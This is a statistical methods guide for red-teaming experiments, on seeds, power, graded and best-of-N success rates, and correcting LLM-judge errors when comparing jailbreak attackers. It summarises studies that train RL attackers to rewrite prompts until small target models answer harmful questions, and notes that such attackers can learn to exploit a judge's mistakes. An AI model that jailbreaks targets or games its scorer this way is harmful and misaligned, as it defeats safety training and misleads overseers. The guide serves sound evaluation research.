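*A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack experiment with several seeds and published intervals, which is rare. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. The attacker is a small neural network that chooses how to rewrite a prompt template, and a separate language model does the rewriting. One arm used a sparse reward, given only when an answer came close enough to a reference answer. The other used a dense reward, which also gave partial credit for less similar answers.

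The researchers trained five seeds per arm against each target, using 20 harmful questions, and reported the average ASR with a bootstrapped 95% interval. They didn't publish the results for each seed, so we have to estimate the spread between seeds from the width of the intervals. If an interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, the standard deviation is √5/1.96, or about 1.14, times half the interval's width. For the sparse reward on Llama-3.2-1B, half the width is 5.85 points, which gives a standard deviation of 6.7 points.

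The last two columns below use this approximation, and the p-values come from Welch's test.

| Target | Sparse reward, ASR and interval | Dense reward, ASR and interval | Seed standard deviations, sparse and dense | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.4% (26.5 to 38.2) | 36.8% (35.2 to 38.4) | 6.7 and 1.8 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.4% (28.8 to 34.0) | 35.2% (33.8 to 36.6) | 3.0 and 1.6 | 0.05 |
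| Tiny-aya-global | 59.2% (54.5 to 64.0) | 49.4% (47.4 to 51.3) | 5.4 and 2.2 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.1% (57.2 to 69.0) | 46.4% (44.6 to 48.2) | 6.7 and 2.1 | 0.004 |

The approximation could make the standard deviations too small or too large. If the intervals came from an ordinary bootstrap, which makes them too narrow with five seeds, the true standard deviations would be about 12% larger. But all eight intervals are symmetric to within rounding, which is unusual for a bootstrap of five values. If they came from a t-based formula instead, the standard deviations would be about 30% smaller.

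Two of the conclusions are the same under all three readings. On Llama-3.2-1B, the p-value stays between 0.11 and 0.27, so the 4.4-point gap is unresolved. On Qwen3-4B, it stays below 0.01, and the sparse reward is clearly better. Llama-3.2-3B is borderline, with p-values from 0.01 to 0.06.

The table also contains four comparisons. Colas and colleagues recommend dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 1.25% here. Qwen3-4B passes this stricter threshold, Tiny-aya-global is almost exactly at it, and neither Llama model passes under the main approximation.

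Mohammedalamen and colleagues conclude that dense rewards are one of the main drivers of jailbreaking success, but in these four comparisons the two clearest results favour the sparse reward, by 17 and 10 points. The other two favour the dense reward by about 4 points each. The researchers suggest that partial credit helps against models that refuse more often, since an attacker facing them rarely earns a sparse reward. A second set of experiments, in which filters screened both the prompts and the answers, supports this idea better. The dense reward did better there with every combination of target and filter they tried.

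The spreads are larger under the sparse reward for all four targets, by a factor of about two to four. One would expect this if luck matters more when an attacker rarely earns a reward, although a standard deviation from five seeds is uncertain. The sparse-reward spreads range from 3 to 7 points, which includes the τ of 5 points in the running example. These figures include some testing error, and the attackers choose rewrites instead of writing attacks themselves, so the figures are only a rough guide for other recipes.

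If the true gap on Llama-3.2-1B and the true spread in each arm equal the measured values, detecting the gap with 80% power would take a little over 20 seeds per arm. The study also reports no measurable gain from adding a bonus to the dense reward. With a standard deviation of about 2 points, five seeds per arm give 80% power only for gaps of about 4 points or more, so the study could easily have missed a smaller gain.

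### Pairing runs by seed

A team can sometimes get by with fewer runs by pairing them. It trains one attacker from each arm with seed 1, another two with seed 2, and so on, and then analyses the gain within each pair. If a seed that is lucky for one arm is also lucky for the other, the luck partly cancels out. With a correlation of r between the paired results,

variance of the average gain = (τ_A² + τ_B² − 2rτ_Aτ_B)/S

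This is the same as for separate runs when the correlation r is 0, and seed noise disappears when r is 1 and the spreads are equal. Detecting a gap of one between-seed standard deviation with 80% power takes 18 pairs if r is 0, 10 if r is 0.5 and 4 if r is 0.9. Without pairing, it takes 17 seeds per arm.

Pairing raises the threshold for t because the test estimates the spread from only S gains instead of two lists of S rates. With three pairs, the threshold is 4.30 instead of 2.78. Pairing limits the exact test more. The paired version computes how often random changes of sign would produce an average gain at least as large as the observed one, and S pairs allow only 2^S sign patterns. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 0.25 with three pairs and 0.06 with five, so the test needs at least six pairs to reach the 5% level.

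Two arms that share a seed have the same initial weights and task order. But once the recipes have changed the weights differently, the same random numbers produce different attempts and the runs diverge. Whether the arms' results are still correlated across seeds must therefore be measured.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train models of two sizes on mathematics problems, comparing GRPO with a version that adds a bonus for varied correct solutions. The gains barely varied across seeds. *PolicyLong* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of constructing training data for long documents, without reinforcement learning. Both studies used three paired seeds and reported the spread within each arm, which shows how much the gains would vary if the paired runs were independent.

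| Experiment | Gains on the three seeds, in points | Standard deviation of the gains | Expected from unrelated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.1, 2.4, 2.1 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| Fu and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 2.3, 2.4, 1.9 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Jia and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | 1.74, 1.45, 1.81 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

The first two rows imply correlations of about 0.98 and 0.81, but three pairs are very weak evidence of correlation. Unrelated runs would produce a correlation of at least 0.98 about 6% of the time and at least 0.81 about 20% of the time. Pairing didn't help in the third row.

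Pairing didn't always lower the p-value, even where the gains varied less than expected. For the larger model of Fu and colleagues, a paired t-test gives a p-value of 0.005 and Welch's test gives 0.003, because the paired test's higher threshold cancels out the smaller spread. For the smaller model, pairing lowers the p-value from about 0.009 to 0.002. Jia and colleagues report a p-value of 0.004 from a paired test, but their gap is about ten times the larger of the two spreads, so almost any sensible test would detect it.

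The older evidence from robot control points the other way. In the 2021 experiments by Bjorck and colleagues, paired runs with the same initial weights and first experiences were almost uncorrelated on all five tasks. Both runs in a pair used the same algorithm, so runs from two different training recipes should be even less correlated. With only ten pairs per task, a moderate correlation on any single task is still possible, but a strong one on all five is unlikely.

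One possible reason for the contrast is how soon the runs began to learn. In the mathematics experiments, the model usually solved each problem at least once in eight attempts from the start. During the first third of training, all eight attempts failed in only 7% of groups for the smaller model and 1% for the larger one, so neither arm had to wait for a lucky first success. An attacker with sparse rewards does have to wait, and a lucky attempt that occurs in one arm may not occur in the other, even with the same seed. Attack experiments are therefore more likely to resemble the robot results, although no measurement with trained attackers confirms this.

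Using the same seed numbers in both arms takes no extra compute, but a team should plan its number of runs as if the correlation between the arms were zero. It should also choose between the paired and unpaired test before it sees the results, because picking the smaller of two p-values raises the false positive rate.

When training happens in stages, a team can use a stronger form of pairing to compare two recipes for the final stage. It trains several attackers through the earlier stages, then continues each one under both recipes. In *Climbing the Hill*, the runs that improved sharply were those whose starting attacker was already well prepared, so sharing a starting attacker should matter much more than sharing a random seed. The number of pairs is the number of independently trained starting attackers. Ten continuations of one starting attacker only show which recipe works better from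 that starting point.

### Pairing by task

Testing both arms on the same tasks is a separate decision, and almost always a good one, because it keeps either arm from looking better just by getting easier tasks.

Suppose the average ASR is 7.5%, the within-task correlation is 0.3, and all attackers in an arm find the same tasks hard. If each arm had its own random set of 108 tasks, the choice of tasks alone would give the difference between the arms a standard error of about 2 points, regardless of the number of seeds. If the arms shared the same tasks and their per-task success rates had a correlation of 0.8, this standard error would fall to about 0.9 points. Randomness in training alone would give a standard error of about 1.7 points with 18 seeds per arm and a τ of 5.

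Pairing by task does not reduce that second figure. In a separate analysis, Fu and colleagues compared the variety of correct solutions on 441 problems that both of their trained models could solve. The model trained with the bonus produced 0.37 more distinct strategies per problem (95% interval 0.24 to 0.50, p < 0.0001). This is strong evidence about those two models, but the interval and p-value come from variation between problems, so they don't show how the difference would change with another pair of training runs. Fu and colleagues distinguish this between-problem uncertainty from the variation between seeds.

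A t-test on seed averages has the opposite limitation. When every attacker faces the same tasks, the result generalises to new training runs but not to new tasks. One recipe may be better on these 108 tasks and worse on the next 108, and even a hundred seeds per arm wouldn't reveal that. To generalise to both, a team needs many seeds and many tasks. It also needs a mixed model with random effects for seed, for task, and for how the gap between the arms varies from task to task.

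## Binary success, graded scores and success within several attempts

The calculations so far treat each episode as a success or a failure. Many attack experiments also record how far an attempt got, or count a task as broken if any of several attempts succeeds. These choices measure different things, so the number of seeds and episodes has to be worked out separately for each.

### What near misses can add

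A binary score gives the same zero to an attack that the target ignored and to one that it followed almost to the end. If stronger attackers also produce more near misses, a score that counts near misses gives more evidence from the same episodes. Kaur points out, using a theorem from information theory, that no rescoring can add information to a raw result, so a graded score can only recover information that the binary score discarded.

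A graded score raises power if it increases the ratio of the gap between the arms to the standard error of that gap. A bigger gap alone is not enough. For example, scoring from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies both the gap and its standard error by 100, so power stays the same.

Suppose a team grades each episode from 0 to 3 and compares a reference attacker with three others:

| Outcome | Reference | Better throughout | Better at the last step | More near misses only |
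|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: target ignores the instruction | 70% | 55% | 70% | 55% |
| 1: target mentions it | 15% | 20% | 15% | 25% |
| 2: target starts the task | 10% | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| 3: target completes it | 5% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Average score | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Variance of the score | 0.75 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The sample-size formula for two attackers also works for graded scores if the variance of the score replaces p(1 − p). For the attacker that is better throughout, it gives 7.85 × (0.75 + 1.06)/0.30², or about 160 episodes per attacker. Comparing the same two attackers by success alone (5% against 10%) takes about 435 episodes per attacker.

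The attacker that is better only at the last step has the same 10% ASR, but its average score is just 0.05 above the reference. Near misses now add noise without adding to the gap, and the graded comparison takes about 5,300 episodes. In the last column, the success rate doesn't change, but a graded test on about 300 episodes per attacker detects a real difference in average score 80% of the time.

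The graded score helps in the first comparison mainly because near misses are more common than successes. The four levels themselves add little, since counting any progress as a success gives rates of 30% and 45%, which also take about 160 episodes to tell apart.

When a team compares training recipes instead of finished attackers, a graded score may not reduce the spread between seeds. In the running example, 100 episodes per seed required 21 seeds per arm, and removing all testing error only lowered that to 17. A graded score can reduce the requirement by more than four seeds only if it widens the gap between recipes relative to the spread between seeds. It might do so when some runs never start succeeding, because runs that all end at 0% ASR can still differ in how close they came to success.

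For most graded scores, including continuous scores between 0 and 1, the simplest valid test is again to average each attacker's scores and compare the averages with Welch's t-test or a permutation test. Individual scores may be bounded or pile up at zero, but averages over hundreds of episodes are much closer to normally distributed.

Averaging assumes that a step from 0 to 1 is worth as much as a step from 2 to 3. If the team can't justify that, it can use methods that use only the order of the levels. The Mann-Whitney test is based on how often a random episode from one attacker outscores a random episode from the other. A proportional-odds model estimates a single factor by which one arm multiplies the odds of reaching each level or higher. This model fits well for the attacker that is better throughout, with factors of 1.9, 1.9 and 2.1, but not for the one that is better at the last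 step, with factors of 1, 1 and 2.1. Both methods still need one summary per seed or a random effect for seeds.

### Similarity and success in the jailbreaking study

Mohammedalamen and colleagues published a binary and a graded measure for the same attacks, so we can check whether the graded one separates the arms better. The graded measure is the similarity between numerical representations of the target's answer and a reference answer. The binary measure counts an answer as a success if this similarity is at least 0.7 and the answer contains no refusal words.

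The study also included an untrained baseline, in which the harmful questions went to the target unmodified. On Llama-3.2-1B, the ASR rose from 13.75% at baseline to 32.4% with the sparse reward, while average similarity rose from 0.58 to 0.61. The table shows these gains for all four targets. Each ratio is the gain divided by its standard error, which is estimated from the published intervals over five seeds.

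| Target | Gain in ASR | Ratio for ASR | Gain in similarity | Ratio for similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18.7 points | 2.8 | 0.03 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.4 points | 1.4 | 0.05 | 1.8 |
| Tiny-aya-global | 20.4 points | 3.5 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.8 points | 6.4 | 0.24 | 7.6 |

On Llama-3.2-1B, the graded score, similarity, separates the arms less well than ASR does. Because the number of seeds needed depends on the square of this ratio, similarity would need about three times as many seeds as ASR to reach the same ratio. The published similarities have only two decimals, so the true ratio for similarity could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 2.7, still below the 2.8 for ASR.

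Among the other targets, ASR does better on Tiny-aya-global, similarity does better on Qwen3-4B, and rounding could account for the difference on Llama-3.2-3B. The ratios are also noisy with five seeds. A graded score therefore isn't reliably more sensitive than a binary one, and a team has to check which is more sensitive on pilot data from its own experiment.

The table also shows that similarity and ASR are only loosely connected. Similarity rose more on Llama-3.2-3B than on Tiny-aya-global, but ASR rose by only 6 points on Llama-3.2-3B and by 20 on Tiny-aya-global. If a typical answer moves from 0.50 to 0.65, the average rises a lot but no new answer passes the threshold of 0.7. If many answers sit just below the threshold, a small increase in similarity turns many of them into successes. A refusal can also be similar to the reference, since it often discusses the same subject. That may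 be why unmodified questions already scored 0.58 on Llama-3.2-1B.

### Testing on the training reward

The dense-reward arm in this study was trained to increase average similarity, which is also the graded test score. Reinforcement learning can raise the reward in ways that have nothing to do with real success, so this arm can score better than an arm trained on something else even if its attacks are no more useful.

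There is little sign that this distorted the comparison. Similarity and ASR rank the two reward types the same way on all four targets, and on Qwen3-4B and Tiny-aya-global the dense arm had the lower similarity despite being trained on it. But the two measures aren't independent, because both use the same similarity calculation. So does the sparse reward, which is given when similarity exceeds 0.7. If the calculation scores some kind of useless answer too highly, every number in the study is affected.

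*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels of answers to jailbreak attempts. One measure was the probability that a judge scores a random harmful answer above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On Llama-3.1-8B, the judge JailJudge reached 0.64 for answers to one search-based attack, but 0.48 for a version of the attack that used a judge's feedback to improve. Human ratings of harm stayed largely flat during the optimisation of several attacks.

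These results make judges look worse than they would over all answers. People labelled only the answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. Still, flagged answers determine the attack success rate (ASR). A team that trains on one scorer should test with another and have people read a sample of the claimed successes.

### Success within k attempts

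ASR@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every task has the same success probability p and attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In *Climbing the Hill*, the attacker that trained on GPT-5-nano, Luna and Terra in turn succeeded in 18.3% of its attempts against Terra. If all tasks were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would succeed on 1 − 0.817^10, or about 87%, of tasks. Yin and colleagues observed 45.0%. Without further training, the same attacker succeeded in 2.9% of its attempts against GPT-5.6-Sol. The same calculation gives 25% within ten attempts, but the observed figure was 7.3%.

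The formula fails because the tasks aren't equally hard. Each task i has its own success probability pᵢ, and the true ASR@k is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k over tasks. Extra attempts add little on tasks where the attack succeeds almost every time or almost never. For a given average p, the formula therefore gives the highest possible ASR@k.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) model the spread of these probabilities with a beta distribution. Fitting one to the 18.3% and 45.0% success rates against Terra gives a within-task correlation of about 0.47. If the fitted curve still held at 100 attempts per case, about a third of the cases would remain unbroken.

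The ordinary ASR measures how often an attempt succeeds, which matters if one failed attempt raises an alarm, whereas ASR@k measures how many tasks are vulnerable to an attacker who can make k attempts.

Success on a single attempt and success within k attempts can disagree about which attack is better. Feng and colleagues compared a trained attacker with a method that makes random changes to the letters of a prompt, both against GPT-4.1-mini. The trained attacker did better on single attempts, but the random method overtook it by the fifteenth attempt and led by 93% to 75% after a thousand. In *Climbing the Hill*, an attacker trained further against Muse-Spark-1.2 had an ASR of 57.3% on daily-life tasks and 45.1% on shopping tasks. Within ten attempts, the rates for the two kinds of task were nearly equal, at 73.5% and 74.4%. A team should therefore choose k before it sees the results.

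If a team makes exactly k attempts per task, it can simply count the tasks with a success. If it makes N attempts, more than k, and c of them succeed, it can use all of them with

ASR@k for one task = 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from N. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. Feng and colleagues credit this estimate to a 2021 paper on code generation. With one success in 20 attempts and k = 10, half of the possible sets of ten include the success, so the estimate is 50%. Putting the measured rate of 5% into the equal-tasks formula gives 40%. The first method is right on average, and the second is too low on average.

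The unbiased estimate needs at least k attempts per task. Feng and colleagues used their beta model to predict success within 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts, and its predictions differed from the measured value by 1.7 points on average. Predictions made by putting each task's measured rate into the formula were off by 12 points.

ASR@k often produces larger gaps between arms, but not necessarily more power. If all tasks are equally hard, ASRs of 5% and 10% become ASR@10 values of 40% and 65%. Detecting that difference takes about 59 tasks per attacker, or 590 attempts, compared with 435 attempts for the ordinary ASR. ASR@10 records only whether any of the ten attempts succeeded, so it counts one success the same as nine.

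### When the scorer makes mistakes

The judge's errors change the measured rate too. Let f be the false-success rate, the chance that the judge counts a failed attack as a success, and let u be the miss rate, the chance that it counts a success as a failure. Then

measured ASR = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)f

Suppose f is 1% and the judge misses no successes. True ASRs of 1% and 2% then appear as about 2% and 3%. The gap is almost unchanged, but the extra apparent successes add noise, which raises the number of episodes needed per attacker from about 2,300 to about 3,900. Doubling the true success rate also increases the measured rate by only about half.

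When success is rare, a judge's missed successes matter less than its false ones. Nearly every episode is a failure, so even a small false-success rate applies to a very large number of episodes. A judge that misses one success in five but never counts a failure as a success raises the requirement only to about 2,900.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw rate is too high whenever the true rate is below f/(f + u), where f is the judge's false-success rate and u is its miss rate. With a false-success rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%, a judge overstates every ASR below about 9%.

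False successes also accumulate over attempts. On a task that the attacker can never break, a judge with a 1% false-success rate reports at least one success 10% of the time after ten attempts and 63% of the time after 100, if its errors are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per question. In one comparison, this attack had the highest raw ASR, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its flagged answers that people also considered harmful. This adjustment is rough because it ignores successes that the judge missed, and because a question with several flagged answers is more likely to include a real success.

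Two judges sometimes disagree because they count different things, and neither is simply wrong. Feng and colleagues scored the same random-letters attack on Llama-3.1-8B with two judges and got success rates of 98% and 88% within 1,000 attempts. As Kaur notes, the scoring rule defines which event is counted, and therefore defines p. A team that changes its judge between arms is measuring a different quantity in each arm.

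### Correcting a rate with hand-checked answers

If the team knows f and u, it can reverse the formula:

corrected ASR = (measured ASR − f)/(1 − f − u)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which comes from medical testing. In practice, people estimate f and u by checking a sample of answers by hand, and those estimates have errors of their own. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate, with r for the measured ASR, p for the corrected one, and m₀ and m₁ for the numbers of true failures and true successes in the sample:

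variance = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² u(1 − u)/m₁]/(1 − f − u)²

Suppose an attacker has a measured ASR of 3% over 2,300 episodes, and the hand-checked sample gives an f of 1% and a u of 10%. The corrected ASR is 0.02/0.89, or 2.2%. The test episodes contribute a standard error of 0.40 points. If the sample contains 200 true failures and 50 true successes, the failures contribute 0.77 points and the successes 0.11. The hand-checked failures are the largest source of error, and the team would need about 750 of them to reduce their contribution to that of the test episodes.

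Lee and colleagues propose checking a small pilot sample first, for example ten answers of each type, and then dividing the remaining checks between the two types to make the interval as short as possible. In this example, the best split is about fourteen true failures for every true success. But if the error rate is near 1%, a pilot with ten true failures would contain no false successes about nine times out of ten, so it gives little information about that rate.

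The correction can be useless when the sample is too small. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a judge that checks whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the estimate of how well the judge recognised missing items relied on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

When success is rare, it often takes less work to have a person read every claimed success. A measured ASR of 3% over 2,300 episodes, for example, means reading only 69 episodes. This removes every false success without estimating f. Missed successes remain, and the team can look for them in a random sample of the claimed failures.

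A team can also use hand labels to calibrate a graded score, by estimating the probability that an answer with a given score is a real success. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found this substantially more sample-efficient than correcting a binary verdict. But the calibrated estimates were off by 14 points when the share of successes in the checked sample was far from the share in the test data, while the Rogan-Gladen correction stayed within one point. A team that wants to calibrate a graded score should therefore hand-check a random sample of the test episodes.

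### When the judge treats the arms differently

If the judge has the same error rates in both arms, the errors shrink the measured gap but don't reverse it, as long as the judge is better than chance. Unequal error rates can reverse the gap, and running more seeds or episodes doesn't correct this. Suppose arm A has a true ASR of 3% and arm B has 2%, but the false-success rate is 1% for arm A and 3% for arm B. The measured ASRs are then 4.0% and 4.9%, so the weaker arm looks stronger.

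This is likely with trained attackers, because an attacker rewarded by a judge can learn to exploit that judge's mistakes. The judge's accuracy can also depend on the target model. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain harmful questions and 58% of a larger Gemma model's, on data balanced between harmful and harmless answers.

Using one correction for both arms doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, summarises a judge's quality as J = 1 − f − u, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The correction divides by J, so a poor judge magnifies any mismatch between the arms. Fiedler compared two language models on biology questions. One judge had a J of 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's, and another judge had 0.18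 and 0.53. A shared correction produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

A team therefore needs hand-checked answers from each arm, ideally spread over several seeds, since each run may expose different weaknesses in the judge. Fiedler suggests reporting J for each arm with a confidence interval for the difference. The arms can share a correction only if that interval includes zero, but this doesn't prove that sharing is safe, especially when the arms are close or the sample is small.

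With separate samples, PPI++ often works better than the Rogan-Gladen correction. It takes the success rate that people found in the checked sample and adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's rate on the full test and its rate on that sample. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ remained reliable even with poor judges. Each arm's checked answers must be representative of that arm's test, so the method doesn't suit a sample with extra successes added on purpose.

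The final comparison also has to include the uncertainty in the correction. An error in arm B's correction shifts all of arm B's seeds together, so the spread between seeds doesn't reflect it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts for the same kind of uncertainty in its estimate of how often reviewers of scientific papers raised similar points. Each of its 10,000 bootstrap rounds resampled whole papers, drew new error rates for the judge, and recalculated the corrected rate. A team with many seeds could resample seeds instead of papers. With only about five seeds, it is better to calculate the variance from each arm's correction separately and add both to the squared standard error from Welch's test.

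## Pilot runs, early stopping and choosing the best run

The 18 seeds per arm in the running example are based on a guess that τ is 5 points. A team can instead estimate τ from a pilot, a small batch of runs trained before the main experiment. But a small pilot estimates τ so imprecisely that the team also needs to allow for the remaining uncertainty in its plan.

### What three runs can measure

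A pilot has to provide estimates of the average ASR, the between-run standard deviation τ, the share of runs that take off, and the compute needed for a training run and a test episode. One or two runs are enough to estimate the compute. The estimate of average ASR is rougher, with a standard error of τ/√3 from three runs.

To estimate τ, the team takes the standard deviation s of the measured rates and subtracts the part that comes from testing:

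τ̂² = s² − average of p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)/(n − 1)

Suppose three attackers, each trained from a different seed, score 2%, 5% and 11% on 500 episodes each. The standard deviation of their scores, s, is 4.6 points, and the estimated standard deviation of their true rates, τ̂, is 4.5. Longer tests would barely improve this estimate, because most of its error comes from having only three attackers. If true rates are normally distributed and testing error is small, the 95% interval for τ depends only on s and the number of seeds. The number of seeds required grows with τ², so if τ is twice the estimate, the experiment needs four times as many seeds.

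| Seeds in the pilot | 95% interval for τ, as a multiple of the measured value | Highest plausible seed requirement divided by the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | about 145 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 23 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 4 |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran into this problem in their August 2026 study of Greek reasoning, where the measured spread of 4.4 points had an interval of 2.3 to 27.7. They calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 seeds per arm, and that detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. They could not run enough seeds for either. Using the two ends of the interval in the same formula gives a range of 3 to about 400 seeds per arm for the larger effect.

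Small pilots also tend to underestimate the spread, which leads teams to plan too few runs. With three seeds, the measured spread falls below the true one 63% of the time. In 2018, Colas and colleagues worked through an example in which a five-seed pilot, unlucky by one standard deviation, cut the planned number of seeds from 17 to 7. They recommended using 20 seeds for a pilot and rounding the final number up, but few teams that train language models can afford a pilot that large.

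The share of runs that fail is just as uncertain. Kirouane and Petrocheilos read the lowest of their three scores as an occasional failure that affects roughly one run in three. The exact 95% interval for one failure in three runs is 0.8% to 91%. In 2023, Patterson and colleagues described an algorithm that ended very badly in about 5% of runs on a simple navigation task. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including no such failure, which makes the average look too high and the spread too small. Patterson and colleagues needed about 30 runs to estimate the average accurately.

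A pilot must also use the same measure as the main comparison. In the Greek study, changing the seed moved accuracy by 7.7 points and the share of answers without the requested final line from 3% to 41%. But all three models reasoned in Greek equally consistently, and the typical length of their reasoning varied only from 132 to 152 words. So a small spread in an attacker's similarity scores is not evidence that its ASR varies little.

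### Planning around the doubt

The most cautious approach is to plan for a τ larger than the measured one. *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial* describes a method from medicine that uses an upper confidence limit for the variance:

s²_upper = s² × k/χ²

Here k is the degrees of freedom (one less than the number of seeds for a single arm), and χ² is the 20th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. The true variance then lies below the limit in 80% of pilots. With three seeds, the method multiplies the measured standard deviation by 2.1 and the required number of seeds by 4.5. The Greek study would need about 46 seeds per arm instead of 11.

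This protection adds many runs. *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters* found in simulations that the adjustment makes 80% of studies larger than necessary, by up to 50% after small pilots. The excess is much larger after a three-seed pilot, when the typical plan has about three times as many seeds as necessary.

A team can pool the spreads from earlier arms without running any new seeds. It averages the arms' variances, weighting each by its number of seeds minus one. For example, the four sparse-reward arms in the jailbreaking study by Mohammedalamen and colleagues, with five seeds each, give a pooled estimate of 5.7 points with a 95% interval of 4.2 to 8.6. The highest plausible number of seeds required is therefore only about four times the lowest. But pooling assumes that the arms have similar spreads, which is doubtful if some succeed far more often than others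 or only some have runs that fail.

Earlier runs can sometimes also answer the main question. In the Greek study, one accuracy effect still held after the noise was discovered. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated from 15 independently trained models that a second training phase changed accuracy by 6.9 points (permutation test, p = 0.0008).

A team can choose the number of test episodes by trying different sizes. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) checks how well a small batch of games reproduces the comparisons between models from a much larger batch. This works for finished attackers because episodes take little compute. A team planning its training runs doesn't have a larger batch of runs to check against.

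### Calculating power by simulation

The formulas for seeds assume roughly bell-shaped rates and a standard test. A simulation can use any distribution and the exact test the team has planned:

1. Choose a distribution of true ASRs for each arm. A beta distribution with mean p and standard deviation τ has the parameters pm and (1 − p)m, where m = p(1 − p)/τ² − 1. A take-off mixture needs only the share of runs that take off and the ASR they reach.
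2. Draw S true rates for each arm.
3. For each attacker, draw its number of successes in n episodes from a binomial distribution.
4. Run the planned test on the simulated results.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 10,000 times. The share of repetitions that detect the difference is the power.
6. Give both arms the same distribution and repeat. The share of detections is now the false positive rate.
7. Change S and n until both numbers are acceptable.

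The running example works with both distributions. The beta parameters are 0.9 and 17.1 for arm A, and 3.5 and 31.5 for arm B. In the mixture, half of arm A's runs reach 10% and four in five of arm B's reach 12.5%. Suppose the team tests each attacker on 1,000 episodes and plans a permutation test on the seed averages. This case is simple enough to calculate directly, and a simulation should agree to within about a point:

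| Seeds per arm | Power with beta distributions | Power with take-off mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 33% |
| 18 | about 80% | about 80% |

With four seeds per arm, the difference is significant only if every run in one arm beats every run in the other. In the mixture, all four of arm B's runs take off 41% of the time, and they then usually beat all of arm A's attackers, which never do better than 10%. Under the beta distribution, arm A sometimes produces a very strong attacker, which prevents complete separation. With 18 seeds per arm, the averages are close to a bell curve in both cases, so the shape of the underlying distribution hardly matters. A team that can run only a few seeds should therefore simulate several plausible shapes and plan for the one that gives the lowest power.

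*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) suggested a shortcut for estimating power without assuming a distribution. Researchers multiply their pilot scores by, say, 1.25, resample the original and raised scores many times, and count how often the difference is significant. With three pilot runs, though, resampling can only draw those three results and their raised versions, so if no pilot run failed, no simulated run will fail either.

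### Testing before all the seeds are in

Many teams train a few seeds, test for a difference, and train more if the result isn't significant. Each test adds a chance of a false positive. With arms and batches of equal size, testing at the 5% level after every batch gives a false positive rate of about 8% with two tests, 14% with five and 19% with ten. Simulations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* gave similar rates, above 8% for two tests and above 11% for four.

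Group-sequential designs fix this by setting the number of looks in advance and using a stricter threshold at each one than a single test would. The Pocock boundary uses the same threshold every time, which for five looks is a z-score of 2.41, or a p-value of about 0.016. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary starts high and falls as data accumulate, with thresholds of 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04 for five equally spaced looks. It is better suited to adding seeds in stages, because early results from a few runs are unreliable and the final test is almost as powerful as one with no early looks.

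A team that runs at most 20 seeds per arm in batches of five can use the stopping boundaries from a COVID-19 drug trial. *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety* lists O'Brien-Fleming-type thresholds of 4.33, 2.96 and 2.36 for looks at 25%, 50% and 75% of the data, which leaves 2.01 for the final look. With so few seeds, the team should convert these thresholds to p-values and compare them with the p-value of its t-test. The last two columns give the approximate chance of finding a difference by each look, with 1,000 episodes per attacker and a τ of 5 points.

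| Seeds per arm | Stop if the p-value is below | Equivalent t | Gap of 5 points | Gap of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.000015 | 9.3 | under 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.003 | 3.4 | 15% | 81% |
| 15 | 0.018 | 2.5 | 59% | over 99% |
| 20 | 0.044 | 2.1 | 85% | over 99% |

With the 5-point gap of the running example, the team trains about 16 seeds per arm on average and has slightly more power than a fixed design with 18. If the gap is twice as large, the team usually stops at ten. This design also works well when τ is uncertain, because the team doesn't need to know beforehand which case it is in. The team almost never stops at the look after five seeds, but it can discover a broken set-up there.

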